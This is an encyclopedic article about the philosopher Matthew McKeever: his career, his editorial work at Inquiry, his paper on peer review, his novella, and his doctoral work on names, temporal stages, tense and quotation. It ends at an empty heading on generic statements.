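# Matthew McKeever: career, philosophy of language and work on AI

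## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Matthew McKeever is a philosopher of language from Northern Ireland. He received his doctorate from the University of St Andrews in 2016, then worked as a research assistant, first with a group in Oslo and later in Tokyo, while helping to run the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. He has published on names, tense, quotation, generic statements (such as "tigers have stripes") and ideology, and has co-written work on machines that manipulate people. He has also written a novella.

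Four technical terms come up throughout this work. *Reference* is the relation between an expression and what it stands for. In "Joan is a barrister", "Joan" refers to Joan. The *semantic content* of an expression is what it contributes to the meaning of the sentences it occurs in. Replacing "barrister" with "plumber" changes the claim about Joan because the two nouns have different semantic contents.

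An *e-type expression* is one whose only semantic function is to pick out one object. When someone points at a kettle and says "That is hot", the word "that", on the usual view, contributes only the kettle, whereas "the thing on the stove" would also describe it. The "e" stands for "entity", the formal semanticist's term for an individual thing, and is unrelated to the "E-type pronouns" of the philosopher Gareth Evans.

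*Externalism about meaning* is the view that what words mean depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what is in the speaker's head. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still ask a garden centre for an elm and mean an elm, because other people who use the word can tell the trees apart. The example is adapted from one by Hilary Putnam, who did much to make the view famous.

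### The doctorate

McKeever graduated from Trinity College Dublin, according to an interview in The Irish Times, *Can a novel also be a work of philosophy?*. His doctoral thesis, *Against Type E* (2016), dates his admission to St Andrews to September 2012 and its submission to 2 May 2016. The university's repository gives the date of issue as 1 December 2016. In the thesis, which is about 64,000 words long, McKeever argues that a theory of meaning can do without e-type expressions, even for names.

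The repository record lists only one advisor, Herman Cappelen, who has held chairs at St Andrews and Oslo. In the acknowledgements, however, McKeever thanks two supervisors, Cappelen and Josh Dever of the University of Texas at Austin, and says he believes he was the first student they formally supervised together. The acknowledgements are more reliable here, since a repository form can easily omit a second supervisor at another university. Both sources list funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public body. The repository also lists the Royal Institute of Philosophy, while McKeever thanks the Jacobsen Foundation and two research centres, Arché at St Andrews and the Centre for the Study of Mind in Nature (CSMN) in Oslo.

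Some of that money paid for McKeever to travel to Oslo and twice to Texas, where he worked with Dever. He also thanks audiences at the Aristotelian Society in Warwick and the Scots Philosophical Association in Glasgow, both in 2015, and at a small workshop on names in Oslo. He thanks Rachel Sterken and Jessica Pepp, among other academics, for help or company. Six years later, they were two of his three co-authors on a chapter about manipulative machines.

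### Posts after 2016

McKeever's first dated posts come from the author's note to his novella *Coming From Nothing*, which a bookseller dates to 27 April 2018. He was then a research assistant affiliated with ConceptLab at the University of Oslo and editorial assistant of *Inquiry*. ConceptLab, which Cappelen led, worked on conceptual engineering, the study of how people might improve the concepts they use. The note is decent evidence that he held these posts at about the time the book went to press, but it doesn't show when they began. The two years between his thesis and the novella are therefore mostly unaccounted for, apart from a 2017 article on the metaphysics of persistence.

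A second note, on the bookseller Alibris' page *Matthew McKeever*, describes him as a research assistant in philosophy at the University of Tokyo and managing editor of *Inquiry*. It is undated, but it credits him with "half a dozen academic articles, and one book". The book is presumably the novella, so the note dates from 2018 or later. The number of articles would best fit 2021 or 2022. Leaving out the thesis and a book review, the combined publication lists at PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, and Philosophie.ch's *Matthew McKeever* show three pieces in print by the end of 2019, five by the end of 2021 and seven by the end of 2022. This is a weak guess, because philosophy papers often appear online a year or more before they reach a printed issue, and authors count accepted papers too.

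Searches turn up no staff page, CV or personal homepage that dates McKeever's Tokyo post or identifies his present one. One possibility is the University of Hong Kong, where Cappelen now directs the AI & Humanity Lab. The lab's *News* page lists a grant for 2023/4 to "Cappelen, with McKeever", but its *People* page does not include McKeever among the staff, affiliates and visitors. He could have worked on the grant without holding a post at the university, so neither page shows where he was employed.

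These scattered records probably concern one person. The 2018 note links the novella, *Inquiry* and a St Andrews doctorate in the philosophy of language. The Irish Times links the novella and *Inquiry* to a doctorate in formal semantics and to County Down, Northern Ireland. PhilArchive lists the thesis with the later papers, several of them written with Cappelen or Sterken. Cappelen, Ernest Lepore and McKeever also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quotation, whose current version dates from 2023. The Tokyo note has the weakest connection, since it names neither St Andrews nor the novella, but *Inquiry* is unlikely to have employed two Matthew McKeevers, each with one book.

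### *Inquiry*

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss founded *Inquiry* in 1958. The journal now publishes research articles, symposia, special issues, review essays and critical discussions from every area of philosophy. According to its *Current issue* page, the editor first appraises each manuscript and may reject it. The rest go to independent expert referees, and authors and referees are not told each other's identities.

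Sources differ on McKeever's role at the journal. The Irish Times calls him its "editor" in an interview that seems to date from 2019, since McKeever refers to the activism that followed the Parkland school shooting of February 2018 as belonging to the previous year. But Cappelen writes on his web page *Inquiry* that he himself has been Editor-in-Chief since 2013, so the newspaper was probably using the word loosely for someone on the editorial staff. The author's notes are more specific, listing McKeever as editorial assistant in 2018 and managing editor later. This is consistent with a promotion, though its date is unclear. In 2021, *Inquiry* also published a paper by McKeever on tense.

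Cappelen supervised McKeever's doctorate, led the Oslo group McKeever was affiliated with, and edited the journal he worked for. Of McKeever's posts on record, only the one in Tokyo has no visible connection with Cappelen.

### The paper on peer review

While he was working for one journal, McKeever published an argument about journals in another. McKeever (2019), in *The Problem of Peer Review is the Most Important Philosophical Problem*, a ten-page article in *Metaphilosophy*, reasons roughly as follows:

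1. Philosophers should have as one of their aims to produce as much philosophical knowledge as possible.
2. Flaws in peer review cause the loss of a lot of potential philosophical knowledge.
3. So an improved system would bring a lot more philosophical knowledge.
4. So philosophers should, as authors, write papers about how to fix peer review and, as editors, accept such papers when they are good.

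He adds that fixing peer review is itself a philosophical problem, and that it has a solution.

The first premise is fairly modest, since it makes knowledge only one aim among others, but some philosophers would still reject it. Katzav and Vaesen's *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* describes a kind of philosophy that aims only to illuminate or clarify what people already know. Philosophers who work this way could probably accept a version of the argument that replaces "knowledge" with "clarity", so their disagreement does little to weaken it.

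The second premise is an empirical claim, and it is harder to assess than it looks because a paper rejected by one journal can go to another. Philosophy journals do reject most submissions. Using a survey of journals, Katzav and Vaesen calculated an average rejection rate of 88.3 per cent in 2013, ranging from 71 per cent at *The American Journal of Bioethics* to 98 per cent at *The Philosophical Review*. Suppose, very crudely, that every submission has an independent 11.7 per cent chance of acceptance. A paper sent to five journals in turn then has a 46 per cent chance of being accepted somewhere, and a paper sent to ten has a 71 per cent chance. On these assumptions, much of the harm done by peer review is delay, and the papers that are never published are mostly those whose authors give up.

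That calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption, which McKeever's side should attack. If referees everywhere share a prejudice against some method or topic, a paper that goes against it will fail at the tenth journal for the same reason it failed at the first. Rejection rates also leave out papers that nobody writes because they look unpublishable, and bold claims that authors cut to placate a referee. These losses could be large, but they are very hard to measure, so it is difficult to be confident about "a lot" in either direction.

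The weakest step is probably the move from 3 to 4. Even if better peer review would be very valuable, it does not follow that writing papers about it is a good way to get it. Editors, publishers and the universities that count publications would have to change what they do, and a paper in *Metaphilosophy* may have little influence on them. Proposals for reform also have to pass through the system they criticise, so if that system loses good papers, it will lose some good papers about peer review too. Asking editors to accept such papers partly addresses this, but editors already believe they accept good papers.

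The argument also falls short of the title, because showing that a problem is the *most* important one requires comparing it with the alternatives, not just showing that "a lot" of knowledge would be gained. The natural defence is that peer review affects research on every philosophical question. A reform that made the whole discipline 1 per cent more productive would add something to ethics, logic and metaphysics every year, whereas a solution to the problem of free will would mainly help with free will. This is a respectable case for the importance of reform, but it gives less support to the advice to authors, because the value of one more paper on peer review depends on how likely that paper is to bring reform about, and the likelihood presumably falls as more are published.

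These objections have little force against a weaker conclusion, that some philosophers should work on peer review and that editors should not dismiss this work as outside philosophy. *Metaphilosophy*, at least, has continued to publish on the subject. Five years later it published *It takes a village to write a really good paper* (Copeland and Marin 2024), which proposes a framework of norms for reviewing in philosophy.

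### The novella

McKeever finished *Coming From Nothing* at around the time he was writing up his doctorate. Zer0 Books published it two years later, in 2018, as the first in a series of "thought experiment novellas", short books that work through philosophical arguments in their plots. The publisher's description highlights Judith Butler's idea that the body does not determine sexual identity and John Locke's idea that being the same person over time is a matter of memory. The story follows Carrie, from Louisiana, and Jules, a Dubliner with a background in computer science, who meet in a class on feminist theory. In a review, the philosopher John D. Mullen recounts their first conversation, in which Jules dismisses the theory as nonsense and Carrie diagnoses him as an essentialist about gender, someone who thinks that nature rather than convention separates male from female. Mullen also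 noticed passing references to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. He recommended the book but complained that it was sometimes hard to tell who was speaking.

Much of the plot depends on the internet, with good intentions leading to a harmful act committed anonymously online. McKeever told The Irish Times that for most of history, anyone who wanted to be really unpleasant had to accept a reputation for it, but that people can now avoid this by creating a new avatar. He was undecided whether social media makes people less authentic. He thought it tempts them to flatter the popular, but that talking to a great variety of people might also make them more reflective. He also thought authenticity did not guarantee anything good, asking, "what if you're authentically a Nazi?"

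When asked whether philosophical fiction has to sacrifice either the ideas or the narrative, McKeever said he hoped not. He argued that ideas move people whether or not they notice, so nobody can properly tell the story of a life without the ideas behind it. He conceded that novels of ideas often do sacrifice the story, and said he had tried to correct for this in editing but left readers to judge whether he had succeeded.

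## The doctoral thesis on names and reference

In *Against Type E*, McKeever argues against the assumption that a theory of meaning needs e-type expressions. The best-known examples of such expressions are names, on Saul Kripke's account, and demonstratives such as "that", on David Kaplan's. Logicians usually treat variables the same way. Other philosophers had already challenged the assumption for particular kinds of expression. In 1905 Bertrand Russell analysed phrases beginning with "the" as quantifiers, the class of expressions that includes "every woman" and "some woman". In 2012 John Hawthorne and David Manley extended this kind of treatment to names and demonstratives, but not to variables, and McKeever wanted a more thorough challenge. About two-thirds of the thesis deals with names, and the rest extends the argument to belief reports by way of quotation.

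### Why names might be predicates

On Kripke's account, the meaning of a name is just its bearer. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and someone further along this chain of speakers can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Predicativists hold instead that a name is a predicate, true of things in the way "barrister" is. Their best evidence is that names often behave like common nouns. English speakers say "An Alfred from Princeton joined the club", and Italian speakers can put an article before a name, as in "la Maria dorme" ("Maria is sleeping"). Pronouns are much less flexible, since nobody says "Every she left". This is a difficulty for variabilism, a rival theory that treats names as variables, much like pronouns.

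In "Joan is happy" the name has no article. Predicativists such as Delia Graff Fara usually say it has a silent "the", so that the sentence means roughly "The Joan is happy". McKeever agrees that names are predicates but rejects the silent article, because names can be used where phrases with "the" cannot. A lecturer can open with "Robert Russell was an obscure soldier in the Crimean war" to an audience that has never heard of him, whereas opening with "the soldier in the Crimean war" would confuse them. Similarly, someone who opens a box of nominations for class president and finds two slips that both read "Sam" can say "I hope Sam and Sam get on." If each "Sam" meant "the Sam", the speaker would need a way to tell the two apart, which they don't have.

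He also finds a regress. Many people may share the name "Anaximander", so "the Anaximander" needs something to narrow it down, perhaps "the philosopher from Turkey". But "Turkey" is also a name, and there is a Turkey in Texas, so that description needs narrowing too. Kripke's chain of speakers avoids the regress, and McKeever later adopts this idea. The drawback is that his theory makes names ambiguous, with a separate predicate "Joan" for each Joan.

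These cases are stronger evidence against the silent "the" than for the view that names are predicates. Kripke's account, for instance, easily handles the Robert Russell case. McKeever admits that the semantics of names remains very unclear, and concludes from the evidence only that names very often behave like predicates.

### "Joan is happy", twice

On the standard view, "Joan" stands for a person and "is happy" stands for a function that maps a person to "true" if that person is happy and "false" otherwise. Combining the words means applying the function to Joan. Semanticists write the type of the name as *e* and the type of the predicate as ⟨*e*,*t*⟩, a function from entities to truth values.

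If "Joan" is a predicate too, there is no person for the function to apply to. McKeever therefore takes over an idea of Paul Pietroski's, that putting words together means "and". This already looks right for "Polish man", which is true of whatever is Polish and a man. By the same rule, "Joan" and "happy" together are true of whatever is Joan and happy. To turn this into a claim, McKeever adds a silent "there is something":

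∃x (Joan(x) & happy(x))

The formula reads "there is something that is Joan and is happy". The things in question, however, are not whole people. They are *stages*, temporal parts that last only an instant, and "Joan" is true of Joan's stages. This creates a difficulty with a predicate like "ate a banana", because nobody eats a banana in an instant. McKeever's solution is to make the silent quantifier plural, which he marks by doubling the letter:

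∃xx (Joan(xx) & happy(xx))

Now the sentence means that there are some stages which are Joan's and which together are happy.

Chapter 6 extends this to tense by treating the past as one more predicate of stages. "Joan was happy" adds PAST(xx), so the happy stages must be past. The position of PAST also explains why "The president was a child" has two readings. The sentence means that today's president was once a child if PAST attaches to "child", and that a past president was a child while in office if it attaches to "president".

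Quantifiers need a more complex treatment. "Every woman swam" generalises about women, but on this view each woman is many stages, so "woman" has to stand for many groups of stages at once. McKeever therefore uses *superplural* reference, which is to plural reference roughly what plural reference is to singular. He takes the logic from Agustín Rayo and uses Øystein Linnebo and David Nicolas's argument that English already contains such reference. In "Those people, the Smiths, and we are facing off in the three-legged race", the competitors are pairs, and no pair is facing off by itself. "Every woman swam" is then true if every woman has some stages among the swimming stages. Overtly plural quantifiers, as in "Some men carried the piano", require a further level of reference, which McKeever admits he cannot explain in ordinary English.

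McKeever's detailed rules fit badly with his reason for using plural reference. On these rules, "laughs" refers to all the laughing stages, and "Joan laughs" is true if some of Joan's stages are *among* them. But if several stages are among the laughing ones, so is each one individually. Applied to "ate a banana", the rule would count a single instantaneous stage of John as having eaten a banana, which plural reference was supposed to prevent. McKeever mentions an alternative on which a verb like "laughs" refers superplurally, to each lot of stages that laughs together, and says he is unsure which is better. The banana example seems to be a good reason to choose the alternative.

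It is also unclear how much of type *e* McKeever has eliminated. His formulas still contain variables, which Hawthorne and Manley left alone, and he describes names as "plurally referring" to stages. None of these expressions picks out exactly one object, so they do not meet the definition of an e-type expression. A follower of Kripke could fairly reply that a name still just refers, but to more than one thing.

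### Worms and stages

McKeever's thesis relies on temporal parts, and philosophers disagree about whether ordinary objects have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* describes the two most popular positions. Perdurantists believe that animals, boats and planets have temporal parts, and endurantists deny it. Endurantists usually hold that the whole of a person is present whenever that person exists.

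One argument for temporal parts starts with a lump of clay that a sculptor forms into a statue and later squashes. The lump is older than the statue, so they seem to be two objects, yet for a while they occupy exactly the same space. Believers in temporal parts say that the lump and the statue share some temporal parts but not others, much as Interstates 70 and 76 share a stretch of road in Pennsylvania. McKeever doesn't think arguments like this settle the matter, since endurantists have replies, and he simply assumes that temporal parts exist.

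Philosophers who accept temporal parts disagree about which things people name and talk about. According to *worm theory*, Joan is the whole series of her temporal parts, a four-dimensional object that extends from her birth to her death. According to *stage theory*, which Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley defend, Joan is a single instantaneous stage. If she was sad yesterday, that is because a suitably related stage, her *counterpart*, was sad then.

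When someone points at the statue and asks how many objects are there, stage theory gives the natural answer of one, because there is one stage. The worm theorist seems to have to count two overlapping worms. But stage theory does badly at counting the people who have ever lived. If each human being is an instantaneous stage, "Over a trillion human beings have existed" is true. Sider replies that people sometimes count worms instead, which McKeever considers a weakness.

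### The problem for stage theory

McKeever published his main objection to stage theory in 2017 as *A Semantic Problem for Stage Theory*, in the journal *Ergo*. After a sentence defining stage theory, the abstract on PhilArchive repeats the opening words of the corresponding section of the thesis, so the article probably grew out of it. The argument in the thesis begins with a common theory of tense, on which "was" is a quantifier over times. "John was happy" means that there is a past time at which John is happy:

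∃t (Past(t) & Happy(John, t))

A stage theorist can adapt this by moving the time from the predicate to the name. "John" then supplies different stages at different times, and the sentence means that some past stage of John's is happy:

∃t (Past(t) & Happy(John-at-t))

The sentence "Kant was born and died in Königsberg" is a problem for stage theory. Kant was born at one time and died at another, so the stage theorist needs two stages. The two past-tense verbs introduce two quantifiers over times, but "Kant" appears only once, so there is only one place for a time. One quantifier therefore binds nothing, and the sentence means that a single instantaneous stage was both born and died. McKeever traces this to a mismatch between stage theory and grammar. Stage theorists need tense to act on names, but tense attaches to verbs.

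He considers several ways out:

- **A silent second "Kant".** The sentence could really be "Kant was born and [Kant] died", with a time for each name. McKeever answers that the sentence joins two verbs, not two sentences. The fix also fails for "Everybody arrived and left safely", where "everybody" would have to govern a silent pronoun in a separate sentence. "Every girl arrived. Then she left" shows that it normally can't.
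- **Tense as an operator.** Some logicians treat the past tense as a phrase like "it was the case that", which attaches to a whole sentence. Two operators would then need two sentences, and the same objection applies.
- **Counterparts in the verb.** "Died" could mean "has a past counterpart who dies". Kant would then have one counterpart who is born and another who dies, with no second name. McKeever grants that this works for the Kant sentence, but argues that it fails for "The president was Reagan then", said of 1984. The thesis dates from Barack Obama's presidency, and Obama has no past counterpart who was Reagan.

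The reply about Reagan is the weakest part of the argument. "The fugitives are in jail" can be about people who were fugitives last week, so any theory must let a noun have its own time. If "president" can have the time 1984, "the president" refers to a stage of Reagan, and the stage theorist can still use counterparts to interpret the verb. Stage theorists already say something close to this about the past. A better objection might be that Kant is dead, so "Kant" has no present stage to refer to, but a stage theorist could let the name refer to a past one. The argument shows that stage theorists need to explain how the parts of a tensed sentence fit together, though probably not that they can't do so.

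### The problem for worm theory, and McKeever's own Kant

The same sentence causes worm theorists no trouble, because one worm can have a part that is born and a part that dies. They do have trouble with "Kant was both alive and dead", said about the night he died. That sounds necessarily false, but if a worm is alive when it has a living part and dead when it has a dead part, then Kant was both that night, since he was alive until eleven and dead by midnight. The natural reply is that the time should be a moment, because Kant never has a living part and a dead part at the same moment. McKeever doesn't discuss this reply, and his objection depends on allowing the time to be as long as a night.

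Wolfgang Schwarz had already rejected simple versions of both theories on a blog, for a different reason. Schwarz concentrated on the stage version in *Semantic Values and Rabbit Pictures* and objected that different things can share a stage. If "Ralph" stands for just one rabbit stage, nothing in that stage settles which of the things that share it is Ralph.

McKeever's theory, Stage Semantics, keeps the stages but doesn't join them into worms or chains of counterparts. Joan's stages have in common that the predicate "Joan" is true of them. On this theory, "Kant was both alive and dead" requires stages that are both alive and dead, and McKeever says there are none. But "Kant lived and died in Königsberg" is true, and it seems to require stages that both live and die. McKeever answers that "and" sometimes works more loosely with plurals. For example, "The boys washed and dried the dishes"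 can be true if three boys washed and the other three dried. Likewise, some of Kant's stages live and others die.

But if "and" can join predicates that are true of different stages of Kant, it is unclear why it can't do so in "alive and dead", which would make that sentence true as well. Perhaps "both" blocks the loose reading, but "Kant was alive and dead that night" sounds almost as bad without it. McKeever admits he has no account of when the loose reading arises. Until he has one, Stage Semantics handles the two sentences no better than worm theory.

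### How far metaphysics may guide semantics

In Chapter 4 of the thesis, McKeever argues that linguistics and metaphysics should influence each other. He is replying to the view, roughly Sider's, that linguists shouldn't have to care whether Joan is a worm. Sider thinks that even if it turned out that there were only particles and no composite objects, linguists could go on using "There are hydrogen atoms" as the truth condition for that sentence, and leave it to metaphysicians to say what makes it true.

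The case for letting semantics guide metaphysics comes from ordinary practice. "John buttered the toast slowly" entails that John buttered the toast. Donald Davidson explained this by supposing that the first sentence is about an event that was both a buttering and slow, which implies that there was a buttering. If the explanation works, it gives some reason to believe in events. Likewise, the Kant sentences could give some reason to prefer one account of temporal parts to another. McKeever does not insist on taking this literally, and allows readers who think of events as a modelling device to think of stages that way too.

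To argue for influence in the other direction, McKeever relies on externalism. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is a substance called XYZ rather than H₂O. Even before anyone there knew chemistry, their word "water" referred to XYZ, because that was the stuff around them. McKeever argues that metaphysics should work the same way, a view he calls *metaphysical externalism*. If Joan is a stage, "Joan" refers to a stage, and if she is an enduring object, it refers to that. Ordinary speakers know and care as little about metaphysics as about chemistry, but he thinks both subjects contain facts that can determine what words refer to.

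The analogy is limited because our rivers contain no XYZ, so the surroundings can settle what "water" refers to. If temporal parts exist, however, someone pointing at Joan is pointing at a stage, and arguably also at a worm that contains it. Worm theorists and stage theorists can therefore agree on what exists and still disagree about what "Joan" refers to. McKeever's use of the two principles partly allows for this. He uses externalism only to conclude that language must be about temporal parts if objects are made up of them, and he uses sentences like the ones about Kant to decide which theory of temporal parts is right. His case therefore depends mostly on the Kant arguments, which have weaknesses.

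### Silent variables

The argument against stage theory assumed that tenses are quantifiers over times. This requires variables for times that speakers never pronounce, and it isn't obvious that sentences contain any. An example from the linguist Barbara Partee gives some reason to posit them. Someone who has just left home says "I didn't turn off the stove". The speaker means a particular time, shortly before leaving, though no word in the sentence refers to it. But contemporary theories of syntax do not seem to include such variables, so a critic could conclude that the quantifier theory is false without looking at any of the evidence for it.

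McKeever answers this critic in *Positing covert variables and the quantifier theory of tense* (*Inquiry*, 2021). He proposes a non-committal view of what semanticists do when they posit silent variables. They may not be describing a language's fundamental syntax, but their work is still productive, because positing variables is an important part of semantics and semantics seems to be making progress. The quantifier theorist therefore need not worry about syntactic commitments.

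It is hard to know how much a field's progress supports any one of its tools. Astronomers improved their predictions for centuries with epicycles, which turned out not to exist. McKeever can accept the comparison, since he claims only that the variables are useful. But then the quantifier theory looks more like a good model than a description of English.

His answer also raises a problem for the 2017 argument. There McKeever objected, partly on syntactic grounds, to the stage theorist's proposal of a silent second "Kant". If semanticists may posit silent variables without syntactic commitments, it is unclear why stage theorists may not do the same with a silent name. He could reply that variables for times have proved useful across many sentences, whereas the silent "Kant" serves only to save stage theory.

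### Objections and responses

McKeever raises three objections to Stage Semantics himself. One is that there is little reason to believe it, because it combines four contested assumptions: that names are predicates, that combining words conjoins their meanings, that stages exist, and that superplural reference is legitimate. He replies that the standard theory also makes assumptions, such as that names only pick out their bearers, and that semanticists have to start somewhere. This is a good defence of exploring the theory but not of believing it. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in each assumption and treats them as independent should be only 24 per cent confident in all four. McKeever concedes that the assumption about superplural reference is the least defended.

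Another objection is that the theory is very complicated. McKeever replies that any theory has to account for the complexity of language somewhere. The standard textbook approach of Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer puts much of it into silent movement and variables, while Pauline Jacobson's theory avoids variables but needs very complicated meanings. He adds that most of his own apparatus is at least familiar, since it comes from Heim and Kratzer and from Rayo.

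The most damaging objection is that Stage Semantics may not be predicativism. The best evidence that names are predicates came from sentences like "An Alfred from Princeton joined the club", where "Alfred" is true of everyone called Alfred. In Stage Semantics, each "Alfred" is true only of one man's stages, so "Every Joan is cruel" should be about the stages of a single Joan, and it plainly isn't. McKeever replies that predicativism is a claim about syntax, which leaves open what each predicate means, and that other predicativists also need something extra to explain "She's a real Einstein". Both points are fair, but he has no account yet of "Every Joan", so his theory fails to explain the evidence that made predicativism attractive. Without that evidence, there is much less reason to give up Kripke's view.

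Published responses are hard to find. PhilArchive lists one citation of the 2021 paper and none of the thesis or the *Ergo* article, though its counts are probably incomplete. The closest later work, Baber's *Stage Names* (2024), is about the same problem rather than McKeever's treatment of it. It sketches a semantics for stage theory in which a person's name refers indeterminately over a class of stages. The semantics is meant for cases where one person splits into two, but it might also help with Kant, since a name that ranges over many stages could supply one stage that is born and another that dies.

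## Papers on quotation, generic statements and ideology

Even if names are predicates, some reports of what people believe seem to need an e-type expression. In the last part of *Against Type E*, McKeever approaches these reports through a kind of quotation that newspapers print every day:

Quine said that quotation "has an anomalous feature".

This is *mixed quotation*. The reporter has to give Quine's exact words only inside the quotation marks. If "quotation" and "citation" were perfect synonyms, the report would be true if Quine's words were "citation has an anomalous feature". It would be false if they were "quotation has a strange characteristic".

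### Does the reporter use the quoted words?

Donald Davidson, who drew attention to such sentences in 1979, thought that the reporter both mentions the quoted words and uses them. If the reporter only mentioned them, they would work like a name, but replacing them with a name gives "Quine said that quotation Ted", which is not a sentence. When a reporter writes that Hillary Clinton said Biden "has always looked out for me", though, "me" means Clinton, not the reporter. Later theorists therefore adjust his view and hold that the quoted words mean whatever the original speaker meant by them. McKeever calls this the Use Assumption and attributes it to six accounts, including one by Cappelen and Lepore.

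He objects that it confuses what speakers mean with what their words mean. Suppose Joan is colour-blind and calls green things "red". She says a green traffic light is definitely red. It sounds false to report that Joan said the light was "definitely red" and spoke truthfully. But if "red" means what Joan meant by it, the report should be true.

Giving the words their meaning in the speaker's community would fix this case, but it fails for new words. When Sarah Palin said she "refudiated" a claim, the word had no meaning in her community. A defender could use the speaker's own meaning where the community has none. McKeever doesn't discuss this combined view, but one of his examples counts against it. A teacher, to catch pupils out, tells them that the class is "barremious" and means nothing by the word. A pupil can still truly report that the teacher said the class was "barremious".

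His other evidence comes from imperatives. He considers "Mary said stop annoying her" ungrammatical, yet a daughter can complain to her mother, "You said 'don't even think about' jumping across that stream." McKeever argues that if the daughter were using the quoted words, her sentence should be ungrammatical too. A misplaced closing quotation mark can't explain every such case, because protesters can also tell a dean, "Last week, you said 'don't even attempt' to come into college today." Moving "today" inside the marks would turn the sentence into a report of a ban on coming in last week.

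A concession later in the chapter weakens this argument. Josh Dever pointed out that McKeever's own theory wrongly allows "Your mum said don't even attempt 'any monkey business'". McKeever replied that unquoted imperatives are unacceptable after "said" for a syntactic reason, which quotation marks remove. If that is right, defenders of the Use Assumption can explain in the same way why the daughter's sentence is acceptable. They would still need to explain how the meaning of an imperative combines with "said", but the sentence would no longer count clearly against them.

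### Quantifying over words

In McKeever's own theory, the reporter doesn't use the quoted words at all. They stand for a function from languages to meanings, so that "queue", in quotation marks, yields queues for English and tails for French. The unquoted word "quotation" becomes a quantifier over words:

∃w (w means *quotation* & Quine said w + "has an anomalous feature")

That is, Quine said some word that means quotation, followed by "has an anomalous feature". An ordinary indirect report is the limiting case, where nothing is in quotation marks. "Quine said that quotation has an anomalous feature" is true if Quine uttered some sentence with that meaning.

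One theory therefore covers direct, indirect and mixed quotation. It doesn't cover "'Cat' has three letters", since functions have no letters, and McKeever leaves such sentences to a separate theory. He also admits that his theory gives the wrong result for translations. Because Kant wrote "sind leer", the theory makes it false that Kant said concepts without intuitions "are empty". Torfinn Huvenes raised the worry that someone who says "I bought an expensive pair of Bruno Magli shoes" has said that he bought a pair of Bruno Magli shoes, though he uttered no sentence with exactly that meaning. McKeever answers that roughly the same meaning is enough, and that context determines how close it must be.

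The formal rule is also too permissive, because it only requires the word to have the right meaning in *some* language. Suppose Anna, speaking English, says "Pain is awful." "Pain" is French for bread, so by this rule Anna said that bread "is awful". Requiring the right meaning in the language Anna was speaking would fix this, but it creates a problem elsewhere. McKeever treats "refudiated" as a word of "Palin English", and if Palin has an English of her own, Joan might have one in which "red" means green, so that she spoke truthfully after all. An externalist could reply that Joan's "red" means red because she is trying to speak the language of the people around her, who had no meaning to supply for "refudiated". But a defender of the Use Assumption could say the same, so the traffic light example gives McKeever less of an advantage than he thinks.

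### Belief reports

The sentence "The president is such that Quine believes he is a spy" seems to need an e-type pronoun. Suppose Quine has seen a man furtively taking photographs on a beach and doesn't know he is the president. The report can be true even though Quine would reject "The president is a spy". So "he" can't contribute the description "the president" and seems to contribute only the man. Philosophers call such reports *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". On the usual account, they attribute a *singular* belief, one directly about a particular person. A *general* belief, such as the belief that the tallest spy is a spy, isn't directly about anyone.

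McKeever thinks this distinction is too unclear to support a theory of meaning. He borrows a case from Mark Sainsbury. Someone notices cheese disappearing overnight, infers there is a mouse, finds its tracks, names it Freddie, films it and finally sees it. There is no clear point at which thoughts about whatever is eating the cheese become thoughts directly about Freddie.

His alternative replaces words with *senses*, Gottlob Frege's term for ways of thinking about a thing:

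∃s (s is a way of thinking of the president & Quine believes s + *is a spy*)

The variable ranges over ways of thinking, not people, so the pronoun no longer has to be e-type. The belief report leaves open how he thinks of the president, just as the mixed quotation leaves open which word for quotation Quine chose.

Without some restriction, this makes *de re* beliefs too easy to have. If the tallest spy happens to be the president, everyone who believes that the tallest spy is a spy would believe, of the president, that he is a spy. McKeever allows the quantifier to be restricted to senses that pick the person out "in a particularly direct way". This solves the problem, but directness is very close to the notion he has just rejected as unclear. He can reply that unclarity does less harm here. "Everyone has left" is often vague about who counts as everyone, but we don't conclude that there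 are two kinds of leaving.

A more sophisticated version of the usual account uses silent variables for possible worlds and makes "the president" behave much like an e-type expression. McKeever says he has no particular criticism of this version and notes only that his own theory treats speech and belief alike. These chapters therefore make a decent case that a theory of belief reports *can* do without type *e*, but only a weak case that it should.

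### The encyclopedia entry

Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever survey the wider subject in *Quotation* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. McKeever presumably joined at a later revision, since the entry first appeared seven years before he began his doctorate. The entry lists six features of quotation that a theory should explain or explain away. One is that replacing a quoted word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. For example, "bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" doesn't. Another is that people can quote symbols they have never seen before.

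They then assess five kinds of theory, which treat a quotation as:

- a name of the quoted expression;
- a description of it, built up from names of its letters or words;
- a way of pointing at it, which was Davidson's view;
- an expression that refers, by a simple rule, to whatever is between the marks;
- a special use of the words to refer to themselves, which the marks merely signal.

All five have difficulties. For instance, if quotations are names, it is hard to explain how people understand a new one without first learning what it names. Mario Gómez-Torrente has replied that people understand the name "East 6th Street" the first time they hear it.

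The authors write that there is no consensus on the right theory of quotation, or even on what it should explain. They leave open how exact a mixed quotation must be. For example, an Italian reporter who replaces a masculine noun with a feminine one has to change the ending of a quoted adjective to match. It is also unsettled whether scare quotes are a kind of mixed quotation, and whether quotations always refer to words or sometimes to shapes, particular inscriptions or concepts.

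The 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quotation had a section called "Mixed Quotation: Semantic or Pragmatic?". The current version leans towards "semantic". On a pragmatic account, a reporter who quotes part of what someone said only implies that the speaker used those words. But then a report that Alan Greenspan called an agreement "quite a surprise to both of us" would literally be about the reporters' surprise.

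The current entry and the thesis both use the example of an American called Meagan who took out the trash "on accident". But the entry also says that a theory must account for the reporter's *use* of the quoted words, and it mentions neither Joan's traffic light nor the imperatives. McKeever may have changed his mind or accepted a compromise with two co-authors whose view he had criticised.

### Generic statements

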